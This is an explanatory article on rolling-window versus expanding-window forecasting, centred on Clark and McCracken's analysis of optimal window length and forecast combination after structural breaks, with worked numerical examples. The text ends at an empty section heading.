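# Rolling-window forecasting and Clark and McCracken's analysis of when it improves predictions

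## How fixed, expanding and rolling windows work

Rolling-window forecasting is a method of statistical prediction for data that arrive over time, such as monthly inflation or daily share prices. For each new forecast, the forecaster re-estimates the model using only the most recent stretch of data, such as the last ten years. People do this when they suspect that the relationship they are estimating has changed, because older observations would then pull the estimates towards a pattern that no longer holds. The drawback is that an estimate from ten years of data is noisier than one from fifty.

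Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, economists who have both worked at regional banks of the US Federal Reserve, studied when rolling windows improve forecasts. Their 2004 paper, *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, compared rolling windows with re-estimating on all the data to date, and with mixtures of the two. They found that using all the data is often hard to beat. Where they could improve on it, a mixture often did better than either all the data or a rolling window of arbitrary fixed length.

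### The forecasting loop

Forecasters can evaluate a procedure by checking how well it would have predicted the past. Clark and McCracken (2010) describe the usual way of doing this in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*. The forecaster picks a date some way into the historical record, called the forecast origin, and estimates the model using only data up to that date. The forecaster then uses the model to predict the value a certain number of periods ahead, called the horizon, and records the error by comparing the prediction with what actually happened. The origin then moves forward one period, and the forecaster repeats these steps until the record runs out. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, gives the example of estimating a model through 1990 to forecast 1991, then moving forward a year.

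These forecasts are out-of-sample, meaning that the forecaster estimates the model without the observation being predicted. This matters because a model with enough parameters can fit random variation in the data used to estimate it, and that fit does not help predict new observations.

The mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, is the average of the squared forecast errors. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the variable being forecast. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Researchers usually report the ratio of a method's MSFE to that of a simple benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark. *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*, a tutorial from the makers of the statistics package Stata, compares two models using 55 quarterly forecasts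 of the change in US inflation. A model using only past inflation had an MSFE of 0.921, and one that also used unemployment had an MSFE of 0.904. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.98, and a formal test is needed to tell whether that two per cent difference is more than luck.

Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP and employment after first publishing them, as Clark and McCracken (2011) point out in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*. If the loop treats 1990 as "today" but runs on the current version of the data, its forecasts use revised figures that nobody had in 1990. Using real-time data, the figures as they stood at each origin, avoids this problem. Interest rates and exchange rates are not revised, so the problem doesn't affect much of finance.

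### Three estimation windows

The loop leaves one thing open: how much of the past goes into the estimate at each origin. Take a regression with a single predictor,

$$y_{t+h} = a + b\,x_t + u_{t+h},$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $x_t$ is something the forecaster knows at date $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $u$ is the part that nobody could have predicted. The forecaster estimates $a$ and $b$ by least squares. Let $R$ be the length of the first estimation window and $P$ the number of forecasts, so that the origins run from $R$ to $R+P-1$ and

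$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=R}^{R+P-1}\left(y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h|t}\right)^2,$$

with $\hat y_{t+h|t}$ standing for the forecast made at origin $t$.

With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates $a$ and $b$ once, on observations 1 to $R$, and keeps those values for all $P$ forecasts. With an expanding window, the forecaster re-estimates at every origin on observations 1 to $t$. Clark and McCracken call this the recursive scheme. A rolling window also means re-estimating at every origin, but on observations $t-R+1$ to $t$, so that each time the newest observation comes in, the oldest goes out. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, lay out the same three schemes by listing the data that enter at successive origins. For a first window of 40 observations the list looks like this:

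| Window | Data at origin 40 | Data at origin 41 | Data at origin 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1–40 | 1–40 | 1–40 |
| Expanding | 1–40 | 1–41 | 1–100 |
| Rolling, length 40 | 1–40 | 2–41 | 61–100 |

All three start from the same estimate and then drift apart. By origin 100 the fixed and rolling windows have no observation in common.

Two details are easy to miss. A fixed window freezes the coefficients only: the forecaster still plugs the latest $x_t$ into the equation, so the forecasts do respond to news. And when the horizon is longer than one period, the most recent values of $x$ cannot yet help with the estimation, because the outcomes that belong to them have not happened. The last usable pair at origin $t$ is $x_{t-h}$ with $y_t$. (Clark and McCracken's formula for the rolling scheme counts $R$ such pairs where the table counts $R$ dates, a difference of $h$ observations that changes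 nothing of substance.)

A longer first window (larger $R$) gives better estimates at the start but leaves fewer forecasts to score (smaller $P$). Clark and McCracken, in their 2010 chapter, found little guidance in the literature on where to split the data, and the ratio $P/R$ in published work has ranged from 0.05 to 10. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, judge that the choice among the three schemes sometimes follows from the application but is more often arbitrary. They cite one direct comparison, by Faust, Rogers and Wright, in which the expanding window almost always had a lower MSFE than the fixed one.

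The rolling window also need not be as long as the first estimation sample. A forecaster with 40 observations can use a rolling window of 20, or change the length as evidence of instability comes in, which is the case Clark and McCracken analysed in 2004.

### Twelve observations

A noise-free example shows how the choice of window affects the forecast. Suppose a series has twelve observations so far. The first eight equal 2 and the last four equal 4. There is no predictor, and the forecast of observation 13 is the average of the observations in the window.

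| Window | Observations averaged | Forecast of observation 13 | Squared error if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, first six | 1–6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expanding | 1–12 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| Rolling, length six | 7–12 | 3.33 | 0.44 |
| Rolling, length four | 9–12 | 4 | 0 |

The expanding window adapts slowly. If the series stays at 4, the expanding average after $N$ observations is $4 - 16/N$, which takes until observation 160 to come within 0.1 of 4. The six-observation rolling average reaches 4 at observation 14, when the last 2 drops out of the window.

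The four-observation window looks perfect here because its length happens to match the time since the change. Its earlier forecasts were less accurate. At origin 8, just before the jump, every window gives a forecast of 2, which is too low by 2, because the change has not yet appeared in the data. Over all five forecasts, from observation 9 to observation 13, the MSFE is 4 for the fixed window, 2.72 for the expanding window, 2 for the rolling six and 1.5 for the rolling four. If the jump is temporary and observation 13 is 2 again, the ranking in the table reverses, with squared errors of 0, 0.44, 1.78 and 4 in the same order.

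Real data also contain noise, which is the reason to use long windows. Let each observation equal the current mean plus an independent disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. An average of $R$ observations then has variance $\sigma^2/R$. Even when the mean has not changed, the expected squared error of the forecast is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/R$. The first term is the noise in the new observation, which no forecast can remove, and the second is the error from estimating the mean from a sample. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives a worked example in which the same $\sigma^2/R$ is part of a rolling average's disadvantage against a forecaster who knows the true parameters.

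If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the estimation variance is 0.25 for a window of four, 0.17 for a window of six and 0.08 for all twelve observations. These variances are small compared with the squared bias that a jump from 2 to 4 causes in the longer windows, so the window of four still has the smallest total error. If the jump is only from 2 to 2.5, the squared bias of the expanding average falls to 0.11, and adding its variance gives a total of 0.19. The rolling window of four has no bias but a total of 0.25, so discarding exactly the observations from before the jump gives a less accurate forecast than keeping all twelve. Clark and McCracken derived a formula for how the best window length depends on the size and date of the change.

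### Why forecasters suspect structural change

In the regression above, a structural break is a lasting change in $a$ or $b$. After the break, the same value of $x$ goes with a different expected value of $y$. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, list several ordinary reasons to expect such changes in economic data, including agencies redefining what they measure, new laws and trading rules, and new technology used by buyers and sellers. They think it implausible that the relationships that matter for forecasting are identical now to those of ten or twenty years ago.

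Stock used the spread between long-term and short-term interest rates, a popular predictor of economic growth, to forecast US GDP growth four quarters ahead. He divided the MSFE by that of a model using only past growth. The ratio was 0.48 for 1971–84, so the spread cut the squared error by about half, but it rose to 2.51 for 1985–99. The ratio for house prices fell from 1.06 to 0.93 between the same periods. A forecaster who switched from the spread to house prices in 1985 would have done well, but Stock notes that this is clear only in hindsight.

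James Stock and Mark Watson made instability a standard concern through a much wider search for it. Stock and Watson (1996), *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, studied how common unstable relationships are and whether adaptive forecasting methods can cope with them. The working-paper version, Stock and Watson (1994), used 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They paired each series with each of the others as a predictor, which gave 5,700 relationships, and ran several stability tests on each. One test, which checks whether coefficients drift over time, rejected stability at the 10% level in more than 70% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if every relationship were stable. The pairs overlap heavily, so they are far from 5,700 independent pieces of evidence, and some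 of the other tests rejected stability much less often, but chance would not produce a gap that large. Where a test designed to find a single break did find one, the dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81 and at the edges of the sample.

The forecasting half of the study is less well known, and its results mostly went against rolling windows. Stock and Watson ran sixteen models through 180 one-month-ahead forecasts, from 1979 to 1993. Some had fixed coefficients, some used an expanding window, some used rolling windows of 120 or 240 months, and some let the coefficients drift from month to month. A fixed or expanding window had the lowest MSFE in 57% of the pairs. Among the models with a predictor, the expanding window beat each of its rivals in at least 64% of the pairs. Re-estimating was worthwhile because the fixed models sometimes failed badly. Discarding old data typically didn't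 help, and the rolling regressions guarded against extreme failures less well than the expanding window did. Stock and Watson caution that the results depend on the forecast period, which was a single fifteen-year stretch.

The same data therefore showed both widespread instability and weak results for rolling windows. The half-unit jump in the example above suggests how this can happen, since a test can detect a change too small for the benefit of a short window to outweigh its extra noise. Rossi also notes that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get better or worse. For example, the squared error can stay the same if a coefficient shifts while the noise in the outcome shrinks. If the predictor becomes more volatile while its coefficient holds steady, the error grows for a forecaster who leaves it out.

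The COVID-19 pandemic raised the same worry more recently. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) evaluates a method for forecasting with many economic variables, with separate results for the years before, during and after the pandemic. It uses a rolling window as the baseline and an expanding window as a check. The two windows led to identical conclusions before the pandemic and broadly the same conclusions during and after it, with minor differences in which methods did relatively better.

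### Habits in finance and macroeconomics

Researchers in finance tend to use rolling windows, while macroeconomists more often use expanding ones. Clark and McCracken noted this pattern in 2004, citing Giacomini and White, and guessed that it arises because financial series are often much longer. They did not think it reflects a difference in how stable the data are, since structural change shows up in both fields. The $\sigma^2/R$ term makes the explanation based on length plausible. Twenty years of daily prices is about 5,000 observations, and discarding half of them reduces precision only slightly. A macroeconomist with quarterly data since 1960 has fewer than 270 observations, and a ten-year window would leave 40.

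Tradition may also influence the choice of window. Giacomini and White trace finance's use of rolling windows, which accommodate relationships that vary slowly, to work by Fama and MacBeth in 1973. In Rossi's survey, forecasts of the equity premium (the return on shares over that on safe assets) all use rolling windows of twenty years, as does the historical average that serves as their benchmark. Macroeconomists still habitually use expanding windows. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), for example, the first estimation window covers 1960 to 1999 and then grows by a quarter at a time. These habits have exceptions, such as the pandemic study, which is macroeconomic but uses a rolling baseline.

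### Two things called "rolling"

The word "rolling" causes confusion because people also apply it to the forecast origin. In every scheme described so far, the origin moves forward one period at a time, and some writers call any such exercise a rolling forecast, even when the estimation window is fixed. In a review of out-of-sample tests, Tashman separates three choices: whether the origin stays put or rolls, whether the forecaster re-estimates the coefficients or only feeds new data into the old equation, and whether the start of the estimation window is fixed or moves.

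The word "rolling" is also ambiguous in software, where Stata's "rolling" command can produce expanding-window forecasts. The Stata tutorial produces its 55 inflation forecasts this way, by adding the "recursive" option, which holds the start of the window in place. The first window covers 218 quarters. A reader who sees "rolling forecasts" in a paper therefore has to check whether the start date of the estimation sample moves, as it does in a rolling window.

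### Forecasting well and judging a model

A rolling window can serve two purposes, and a window that works well for one can work badly for the other. If the purpose is accurate forecasting, only future errors matter, and the window is one of the settings to get right. Giacomini and White therefore compare whole "forecasting methods", each consisting of a model, an estimation technique and a window, so a sound model with badly estimated coefficients counts as a bad method.

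Someone judging a model wants to know something different, such as whether unemployment really helps to predict inflation, and the window is then only part of the test. Clark and McCracken's 2011 survey explains how much the answers to the two questions can differ. When a small model is compared with a larger one that adds predictors to it, a test can correctly find that the added predictors matter even though the small model had the lower MSFE in the data at hand. The small model can have the lower MSFE because the forecaster had too few observations to estimate the larger model's additional coefficients well.

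A forecaster may try as many window lengths as they like, provided that the choice at each origin relies only on data available by then. For a researcher judging a model, trying many lengths is risky, because a result means little if it is reported only for the length at which the favoured model wins. Rossi and Inoue (2011) warn of this in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, and of the opposite error, in which an unlucky length hides real predictive ability. Their tests combine results from a wide range of window sizes.

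Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend the fixed window for checking in retrospect whether a model's forecasts have deteriorated. The twelve observations show why, even though the fixed window forecasts them worst. If observation 13 is 4, the fixed window's errors from observation 9 to observation 13 are all 2, which makes the break easy to see. With the rolling window of four, the errors are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The shrinking errors mean better forecasts, but they also make the break harder to detect.

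## The best window after a single break

In the twelve-observation example with the smaller jump, from 2 to 2.5, using all the data gave a better forecast than using only the latest four observations, but a window of eight would have done slightly better than either. When a series has shifted only once, simple algebra gives the best window length.

### Deriving the window for a mean

Suppose a series has $n$ observations, and the last $m$ of them came after its mean shifted by $d$. Each observation is the mean at that time plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean does not shift again before the date being forecast. The forecaster knows $n$, $m$, $d$ and $\sigma^2$, and averages the latest $R$ observations.

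As long as $R$ is no larger than $m$, the window contains only post-break data. The forecast then has no bias, and a longer window simply makes it less noisy, so the best window is never shorter than $m$. Beyond that point the window takes in $R-m$ old observations, each centred $d$ away from the current mean. They make up a share $(R-m)/R$ of the average and pull it off target by $d(R-m)/R$. On top of the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, a window of $R \ge m$ therefore adds

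$$A(R) = \frac{d^2(R-m)^2}{R^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

to the expected squared error. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the same expression. It is exact in a sample of any size.

The minimum is easiest to find in terms of $q = 1/R$. Since $(R-m)/R = 1-mq$, the added error is $d^2(1-mq)^2 + \sigma^2 q$, which is a parabola in $q$ with a single lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives

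$$1-mq = \frac{\sigma^2}{2md^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R^* = \frac{2m^2d^2}{2md^2-\sigma^2}.$$

The left-hand equation is more useful for intuition because $1-mq$ is the share of old observations in the window. That share should be large when the data are noisy, and small when the shift was large or happened long ago.

The forecaster cannot use more old data than exist. In the full sample the old share is $(n-m)/n$, and if the equation calls for at least that much, the whole sample is the best window. This happens when

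$$2\,\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{m(n-m)}{n} \le 1.$$

The condition also covers the cases where $2md^2 \le \sigma^2$ and the formula for $R^*$ does not apply. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, give the same window and condition. They also show that when $R^*$ is shorter than the full sample, the added error at the optimum is $\sigma^2/m - \sigma^4/(4m^2d^2)$. The first term is the added error of the post-break window, so the second is the reduction from including pre-break observations.

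### A shift of 0.5 and a shift of 0.2

Take $n = 100$, $m = 20$ and $\sigma = 1$, and compare two sizes of shift.

| Window | Added error, $d = 0.5$ | Added error, $d = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Latest 20 (post-break only) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best window | 0.0475 ($R^* = 22$) | 0.034 ($R^* = 53$) |

With the larger shift, the full-sample average is off by 0.4, and nearly all of its added error is bias. Dropping the old data removes most of that error, and adding back two old observations makes almost no difference. With the smaller shift, dropping all the old data hurts accuracy. The best window keeps 33 observations from before the break and the 20 after it, so more than 60% of the window predates the break.

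These numbers are added to a noise variance of 1 to give the total MSFE. For $d = 0.5$, moving from the full sample to the best window cuts the total MSFE from 1.170 to 1.0475, or about 10%. For $d = 0.2$, the same move cuts it by about 0.1%, too little to matter in practice. Pesaran and colleagues made similar calculations for a break five observations before the end of a sample of 100. With a shift of half a standard deviation of the noise, the MSFE was 0.971 times the full-sample value for the post-break window and 0.939 times for the best window. With a shift of two standard deviations, the ratios were 0.260 and 0.259. Fine-tuning the window therefore matters mainly when the break is moderate and recent.

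The full sample forecasts better than the post-break window when $\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\frac{m(n-m)}{n}$ is below 1, and worse when it is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie. With 20 of 100 observations after the break, the tie comes at $d = 0.25$, while the best window of any length is the whole sample for shifts up to 0.18. If the forecaster estimated the shift by subtracting the old average from the new one, the standard error of that estimate would also be 0.25. Discarding the old data therefore gives better forecasts than keeping all of them once the true shift exceeds one standard error of its estimate.

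Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive this tie for regressions and use it to test whether a break was large enough to make the post-break forecast more accurate. A standard break test only checks for any change at all. In FRED-MD, a large database of US macroeconomic and financial series, they found breaks that matter for forecasting two to three times less often than a standard test would indicate. This helps explain Stock and Watson's weak results for rolling windows.

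Much smaller shifts justify a short window when the sample is long. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) has an example with 500 observations and a break exactly halfway. Its procedure drops the older half if the squared difference between the two windows' averages, which is close to $d^2/4$, exceeds a threshold. By the tie condition, dropping that half improves the forecast of the mean once $d$ exceeds about $0.09\sigma$.

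### The best window changes as data accumulate

A forecaster can also use the formula to decide what to do in the months and years after a break. Suppose there are 80 observations from before a shift of 0.2, again with $\sigma = 1$, and new ones arrive one at a time.

| Observations since the break | Best window | Old observations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 (everything) | 80 |
| 15 | 90 | 75 |
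| 20 | 53 | 33 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 67 | 17 |
| 100 | 114 | 14 |

For the first 14 periods the forecaster should ignore the break completely, even if they know its date and size. After that the old data lose their value quickly, and the best window shrinks from 90 observations to 50 within ten periods. It then grows again as data from the new regime accumulate. The number of old observations worth keeping falls towards $\sigma^2/(2d^2)$, which is 12.5 here.

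A rolling window of fixed length can't follow this path. A length of 50 would be best 25 periods after the break, but it would be much too short at the beginning, and at the end it would discard observations from the current regime.

### Clark and McCracken's general result

Most forecasting models use predictors, often including past values of the outcome. Clark and McCracken extended the trade-off to such regressions. They compared an expanding window with a rolling window whose length can change from one forecast origin to the next. Their theorem concerns the expanding window's squared error minus the rolling window's, summed over all forecasts. A positive sum means the rolling window did better.

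As the sample grows, the distribution of this total approaches that of a random quantity with a variance part, a bias part and an interaction part. The variance part comes from estimating the coefficients on noisy data, and would be present even without a break. The bias part comes from averaging over coefficients that no longer apply. The interaction part arises because the forecast error contains both estimation noise and bias, and squaring their sum produces a cross term. In a particular sample, the noise may cancel some of the bias or add to it. These effects average out to zero, so the interaction can change which window forecasts best in a given sample but not which is best on average.

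Without a break, only the variance part is left. Let $T$ be the first forecast origin, and measure time in multiples of it, so that $s = t/T$ is the current origin, $\lambda_R(s)$ the length of the rolling window and $\lambda_P$ the length of the forecast period. The average of the total is then

$$\int_1^{1+\lambda_P} \text{tr}(BV)\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{\lambda_R(s)}\right)ds.$$

Here $B$ is the inverse of the average of $x_t x_t'$, which contains the predictors' squares and cross-products, and $V$ measures how strongly noise disturbs the estimates. The trace $\text{tr}(BV)$ combines them into one positive number that measures estimation noise. A rolling window cannot contain more data than exist, so $\lambda_R(s)$ is at most $s$ and the bracket is never positive. The expanding window is therefore best on average when there is no break.

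Compared with using all $n$ observations, a rolling window of $R$ observations raises the expected squared error of each forecast by about $\text{tr}(BV)(1/R - 1/n)$. With three coefficients, noise variance 1, and a window of 40 out of 100 observations, the increase is $3 \times (0.025 - 0.01) = 0.045$. The proof concerns averages, so a rolling window can still forecast better by chance in a particular stretch of history.

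A single break brings in the bias. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the vector of coefficients, and let $D^2 = \Delta' B^{-1}\Delta$. This is the average squared amount by which the break moves the forecasts, and it plays the role of $d^2$. Write $N$ for $\text{tr}(BV)$. At an origin with $n$ observations, $m$ of them from after the break, the expected advantage of a rolling window of $R \ge m$ over the expanding window is

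$$N\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{R}\right) + D^2\left[\left(\frac{n-m}{n}\right)^2-\left(\frac{R-m}{R}\right)^2\right].$$

This is Corollary 2.1 of the 2004 paper, rearranged and put into the units of the mean example. The first term is the extra noise from using less data, and the second is the squared bias that the shorter window avoids. If $R$ is below $m$, the last square is zero because the rolling window contains no old data.

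Corollary 2.2 gives the window that maximises the advantage. With $\kappa = D^2/N$, it is

$$R^* = \frac{2m^2\kappa}{2m\kappa-1},$$

or the whole sample if $2\kappa\, m(n-m)/n \le 1$. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, $R^*$ approaches $m$. For a simple mean, $\kappa$ equals $d^2/\sigma^2$ and the formula reduces to the one derived above. Clark and McCracken call the solution pointwise optimal, meaning that it is the best length at each origin taken separately.

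The best window is shorter when the break is larger, which raises $\kappa$, and longer when the estimates are noisier, which lowers it. The number of coefficients also matters, because $N$ equals $\sigma^2$ times that number when the noise has constant variance and the forecast is one period ahead. In the earlier case with 20 of 100 observations after the break, if the model has five coefficients and the break still moves the forecasts by 0.5, the best window rises from 22 to 40. The added error is then about 0.19, compared with 0.21 using all the data and 0.25 using only post-break data. The same break therefore no longer justifies discarding the old data, although it did for a simple mean. At longer horizons, successive forecast errors overlap and are correlated. This correlation enters through $V$ and usually favours a longer window when it is positive.

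The formula averages over the possible values of the predictors, but a forecaster knows their current values. Suppose the coefficient on a predictor that averages zero rises by 0.5. The right forecast rises by 1 if the predictor is currently 2, and doesn't change if it is zero. Boot and Pick therefore weight the change in the coefficients by the current predictor values, and point out that, depending on those values, even a large break can be irrelevant to the forecast.

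### Local breaks

Clark and McCracken obtained a formula this simple by assuming that the break is "local", meaning that the coefficients shift by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the sample grows. This assumption is a technical device that keeps the trade-off from disappearing in large-sample theory, not a claim that collecting more data makes past policy changes smaller.

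The theory needs the shift in the mean to shrink as the sample grows. Suppose instead that the shift stays at 0.2 and the last fifth of the sample always comes after the break. With 100 observations, the best window is 53, compared with 20 post-break observations. With 1,000 it is 213, compared with 200, and with 10,000 it is 2,013, compared with 2,000. Estimation noise fades as data accumulate, but the bias from old data does not. A theory with a fixed shift would therefore imply that the post-break window is best for every break, however small, which is bad advice for someone with 100 observations and a shift of 0.2.

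If the shift is instead $2/\sqrt{n}$, it is still 0.2 at 100 observations but only 0.063 at 1,000. The squared bias then falls at the same rate as the estimation noise, so the best window is 53% of the sample at either size. The trade-off between bias and noise that a forecaster faces in a modest sample therefore remains in the large-sample limit, where the mathematics is tractable.

Assuming a local break also avoids a technical problem that arises when past values of $y$ are among the predictors. In that case, a lasting change in the coefficients changes how the predictors behave. Because a local break shrinks as the sample grows, this effect vanishes in the limit, and a single matrix $B$ can describe the predictors before and after the break.

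The assumption is also fairly realistic about how much forecasters can learn. Boot and Pick note that if breaks shrank more slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$, the statistic for detecting them would grow without bound, which does not fit the uncertainty about break dates in practice. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) makes a similar case, noting that tests on real data typically give p-values that are significant but not zero. It gives the example of average GDP growth falling by 0.29 percentage points from 0.88%, a drop of a third that is economically important but not statistically large.

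If a break is local, no amount of data reveals its size accurately enough to determine the best window. In the example with 100 observations, the shift is 0.2 and the standard error of its estimate is 0.25. With 10,000 observations, a local shift would be 0.02 and the standard error 0.025, so the shift would still be only 0.8 standard errors. The best window depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise, and the forecaster can't estimate that ratio consistently, meaning with an error that vanishes as the sample grows.

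The break date is just as hard to estimate. The usual method tries every possible date, fits one mean before it and another after it, and picks the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For shifts of $2/\sqrt{n}$ and $4/\sqrt{n}$, *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* finds that the estimated dates cluster near the edges of the range searched, even when the search leaves out the ends of the sample.

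Clark and McCracken acknowledge the problem but still put ordinary estimates of the break into the formula. In the example with a shift of 0.2, estimation error can distort the window even when the forecaster knows the break date. Estimates one standard error below and above the true shift are −0.05 and 0.45, which give windows of all 100 observations and 23 observations. Using all 100 adds 0.036 to the squared error and using 23 adds 0.044, compared with 0.034 for the best window. Cutting the window too short therefore adds more error here, and the method tends to do this because sampling error inflates the squared estimate of the shift, which averages 0.10 when the true value is 0.04. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, detecting and dating the break caused more trouble than estimating its size.

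### What Pesaran and Timmermann had shown

The idea that a forecaster may want to keep data from before a break predates 2004. Pesaran and Timmermann studied the trade-off between bias and variance in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* (1999). Clark and McCracken built on a 2002 version of that manuscript. Pesaran and Timmermann found that the best window depends on the size of the break, the time since it happened and how closely the model's predictions correlate with outcomes.

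They derived a stopping rule rather than an explicit formula for the window length. The forecaster reapplies the rule to the data at each forecast origin. They also proposed procedures based on a reversed Cusum test. An ordinary Cusum test adds up a model's successive errors and signals a break when the running total strays further than chance would explain. The reversed version starts from the newest observation and works backwards to find how far back the current relationship seems to extend.

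Pesaran and Timmermann (2002), in *Market timing and return prediction under model instability*, used the backward search in a simpler way for stock returns. They used it to find the latest break, then estimated the model on post-break data only. In the mean example, this means choosing $R = m$, which is close to the best choice for a shift of 0.5 but worse than using all the data for a shift of 0.2.

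Clark and McCracken improved on the earlier analysis by replacing its stopping rule with a closed formula and allowing several coefficients instead of one. They summarise the earlier result this way: the best window shortens or stays the same length as time passes since the break. In the mean example, this is true of the number of old observations kept, but the total length eventually rises, as the table of windows after a shift of 0.2 shows.

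Their formula assumes that the noise is equally strong before and after the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, let the noise variance shift as well. For the mean example with $d = 0.5$ and a post-break variance of 1, their solution gives a window of 23 if the pre-break data were half as noisy as the post-break data. If they were twice as noisy, no pre-break observation is worth adding.

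To get exact results, Pesaran and Timmermann assume that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date, past and future. This assumption rules out lagged outcomes as predictors, which Clark and McCracken's theory permits. Pesaran and Timmermann concede that it is unlikely to hold in practice, and they doubt that forecasters can exploit the trade-off directly, since the date and size of a break are hard to estimate. Both pairs of economists eventually recommended combining forecasts from different windows.

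## Why combining expanding and rolling forecasts can beat any single window

A forecaster who averages over a single window has to give an old observation either the same weight as a new one or no weight. Averaging a forecast that uses all the data with one that uses only post-break data keeps the old observations but gives them less weight than new ones.

Clark and McCracken worked out the best way to do this after a single break. In their 2004 paper they let the forecaster choose the length of the rolling window and the weight on the expanding-window forecast together, and looked for the pair with the smallest expected squared error. The best rolling window contains all the post-break observations and nothing older. Let $b=(n-m)/n$ be the share of the sample from before the break. The best weight on the expanding-window forecast is then

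$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1+n\,b(1-b)\,q},$$

and the rest goes to the rolling forecast. Here $q$ is the squared size of the break relative to the estimation noise. For a mean, $q = d^2/\sigma^2$. For a regression,

$$q=\frac{\Delta' B^{-1}\Delta}{\text{tr}(BV)},$$

which is the ratio $\kappa$ that also determines the best single window. This is Corollary 3.2 of the paper. Clark and McCracken concluded from it that, after a break, a forecaster should concentrate on combining forecasts rather than on fine-tuning the window.

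In a linear model, averaging the two forecasts gives the same result as averaging the two sets of coefficients, so the procedure needs only two regressions.

### Deriving the weight for a mean

In the series whose mean shifts by $d$, the full-sample average has a bias of $bd$, and the post-break average has none. A mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the full sample therefore has a bias of $\alpha b d$.

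The variance takes more care, because the two averages share the post-break observations. The mixture equals the full-sample average plus $1-\alpha$ times the gap between the post-break average and the full-sample average. That gap is uncorrelated with the full-sample average and has variance $\sigma^2/m-\sigma^2/n$. The mixture's added error is therefore

$$A(\alpha)=\alpha^2b^2d^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{m}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

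More weight on the full sample raises the bias term and lowers the noise term. Setting the slope to zero gives the formula for $\alpha^*$. With $n=100$, $m=20$ and $\sigma=1$, the two earlier shifts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Added error, $d=0.5$ | Added error, $d=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Latest 20 (post-break only) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best single window | 0.0475 | 0.034 |
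| Best mixture | 0.042 ($\alpha^*=0.20$) | 0.026 ($\alpha^*=0.61$) |

For the shift of 0.2, the best single window cuts the total MSFE by only about 0.1% compared with using all the data. The mixture cuts it by about 1%, which is still small because most of the error is noise that no forecast can remove.

The improvement is larger when the model has more coefficients to estimate. In the regression with five coefficients, where the break moves the forecasts by 0.5, the ratio $q$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and the weight on the expanding forecast rises to 0.56. The combined forecast's added error is 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the best single window, 0.21 for all the data and 0.25 for post-break data alone.

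### Spreading the weight over all the old data

Every observation from before the break is centred on the same outdated mean, so the bias of a weighted average depends only on the total weight on old data, not on how that weight is divided. Spreading the same weight over more old observations reduces the noise it adds.

With a shift of 0.5, the best single window has 22 observations. Two of them are old, with a combined weight of 9%, and they contribute 0.0041 to the variance. Spreading that 9% evenly over all 80 old observations cuts their contribution to 0.0001 and leaves the bias unchanged, which lowers the added error from 0.0475 to 0.0435. Raising the total weight on old data to 16% then lowers the added error to 0.042, because relying a little less on the 20 new observations reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

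The same reasoning explains why the rolling window in the mixture should start exactly at the break. A longer window would give some pre-break observations more weight than others, and a shorter one would do the same among the post-break observations. Either way, the uneven weights add noise without reducing bias.

Pesaran and colleagues reached the same mixture from a more general starting point. They let every observation have its own weight, required only that the weights sum to one, and minimised the expected squared error. The best weights take just two values, one for each side of the break. With a shift of 0.5, each new observation gets a weight of 0.042 and each old one 0.002. With a shift of 0.2, the weights are 0.026 and 0.006. (When $\sigma=1$, the weight on a new observation equals the added error shown in the table.) A single window cannot do better than the mixture, because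 it is also a set of weights summing to one.

In their calculations for a break five observations before the end of a sample of 100, the mixture has a larger advantage over the best single window when the break is small. For a shift of half a standard deviation of the noise, the mixture's MSFE is 0.901 times the full-sample value, compared with 0.939 for the best single window. For a shift of two standard deviations, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.258 and 0.259, because neither method makes much use of the old data after a large break.

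### When the weight falls below one half

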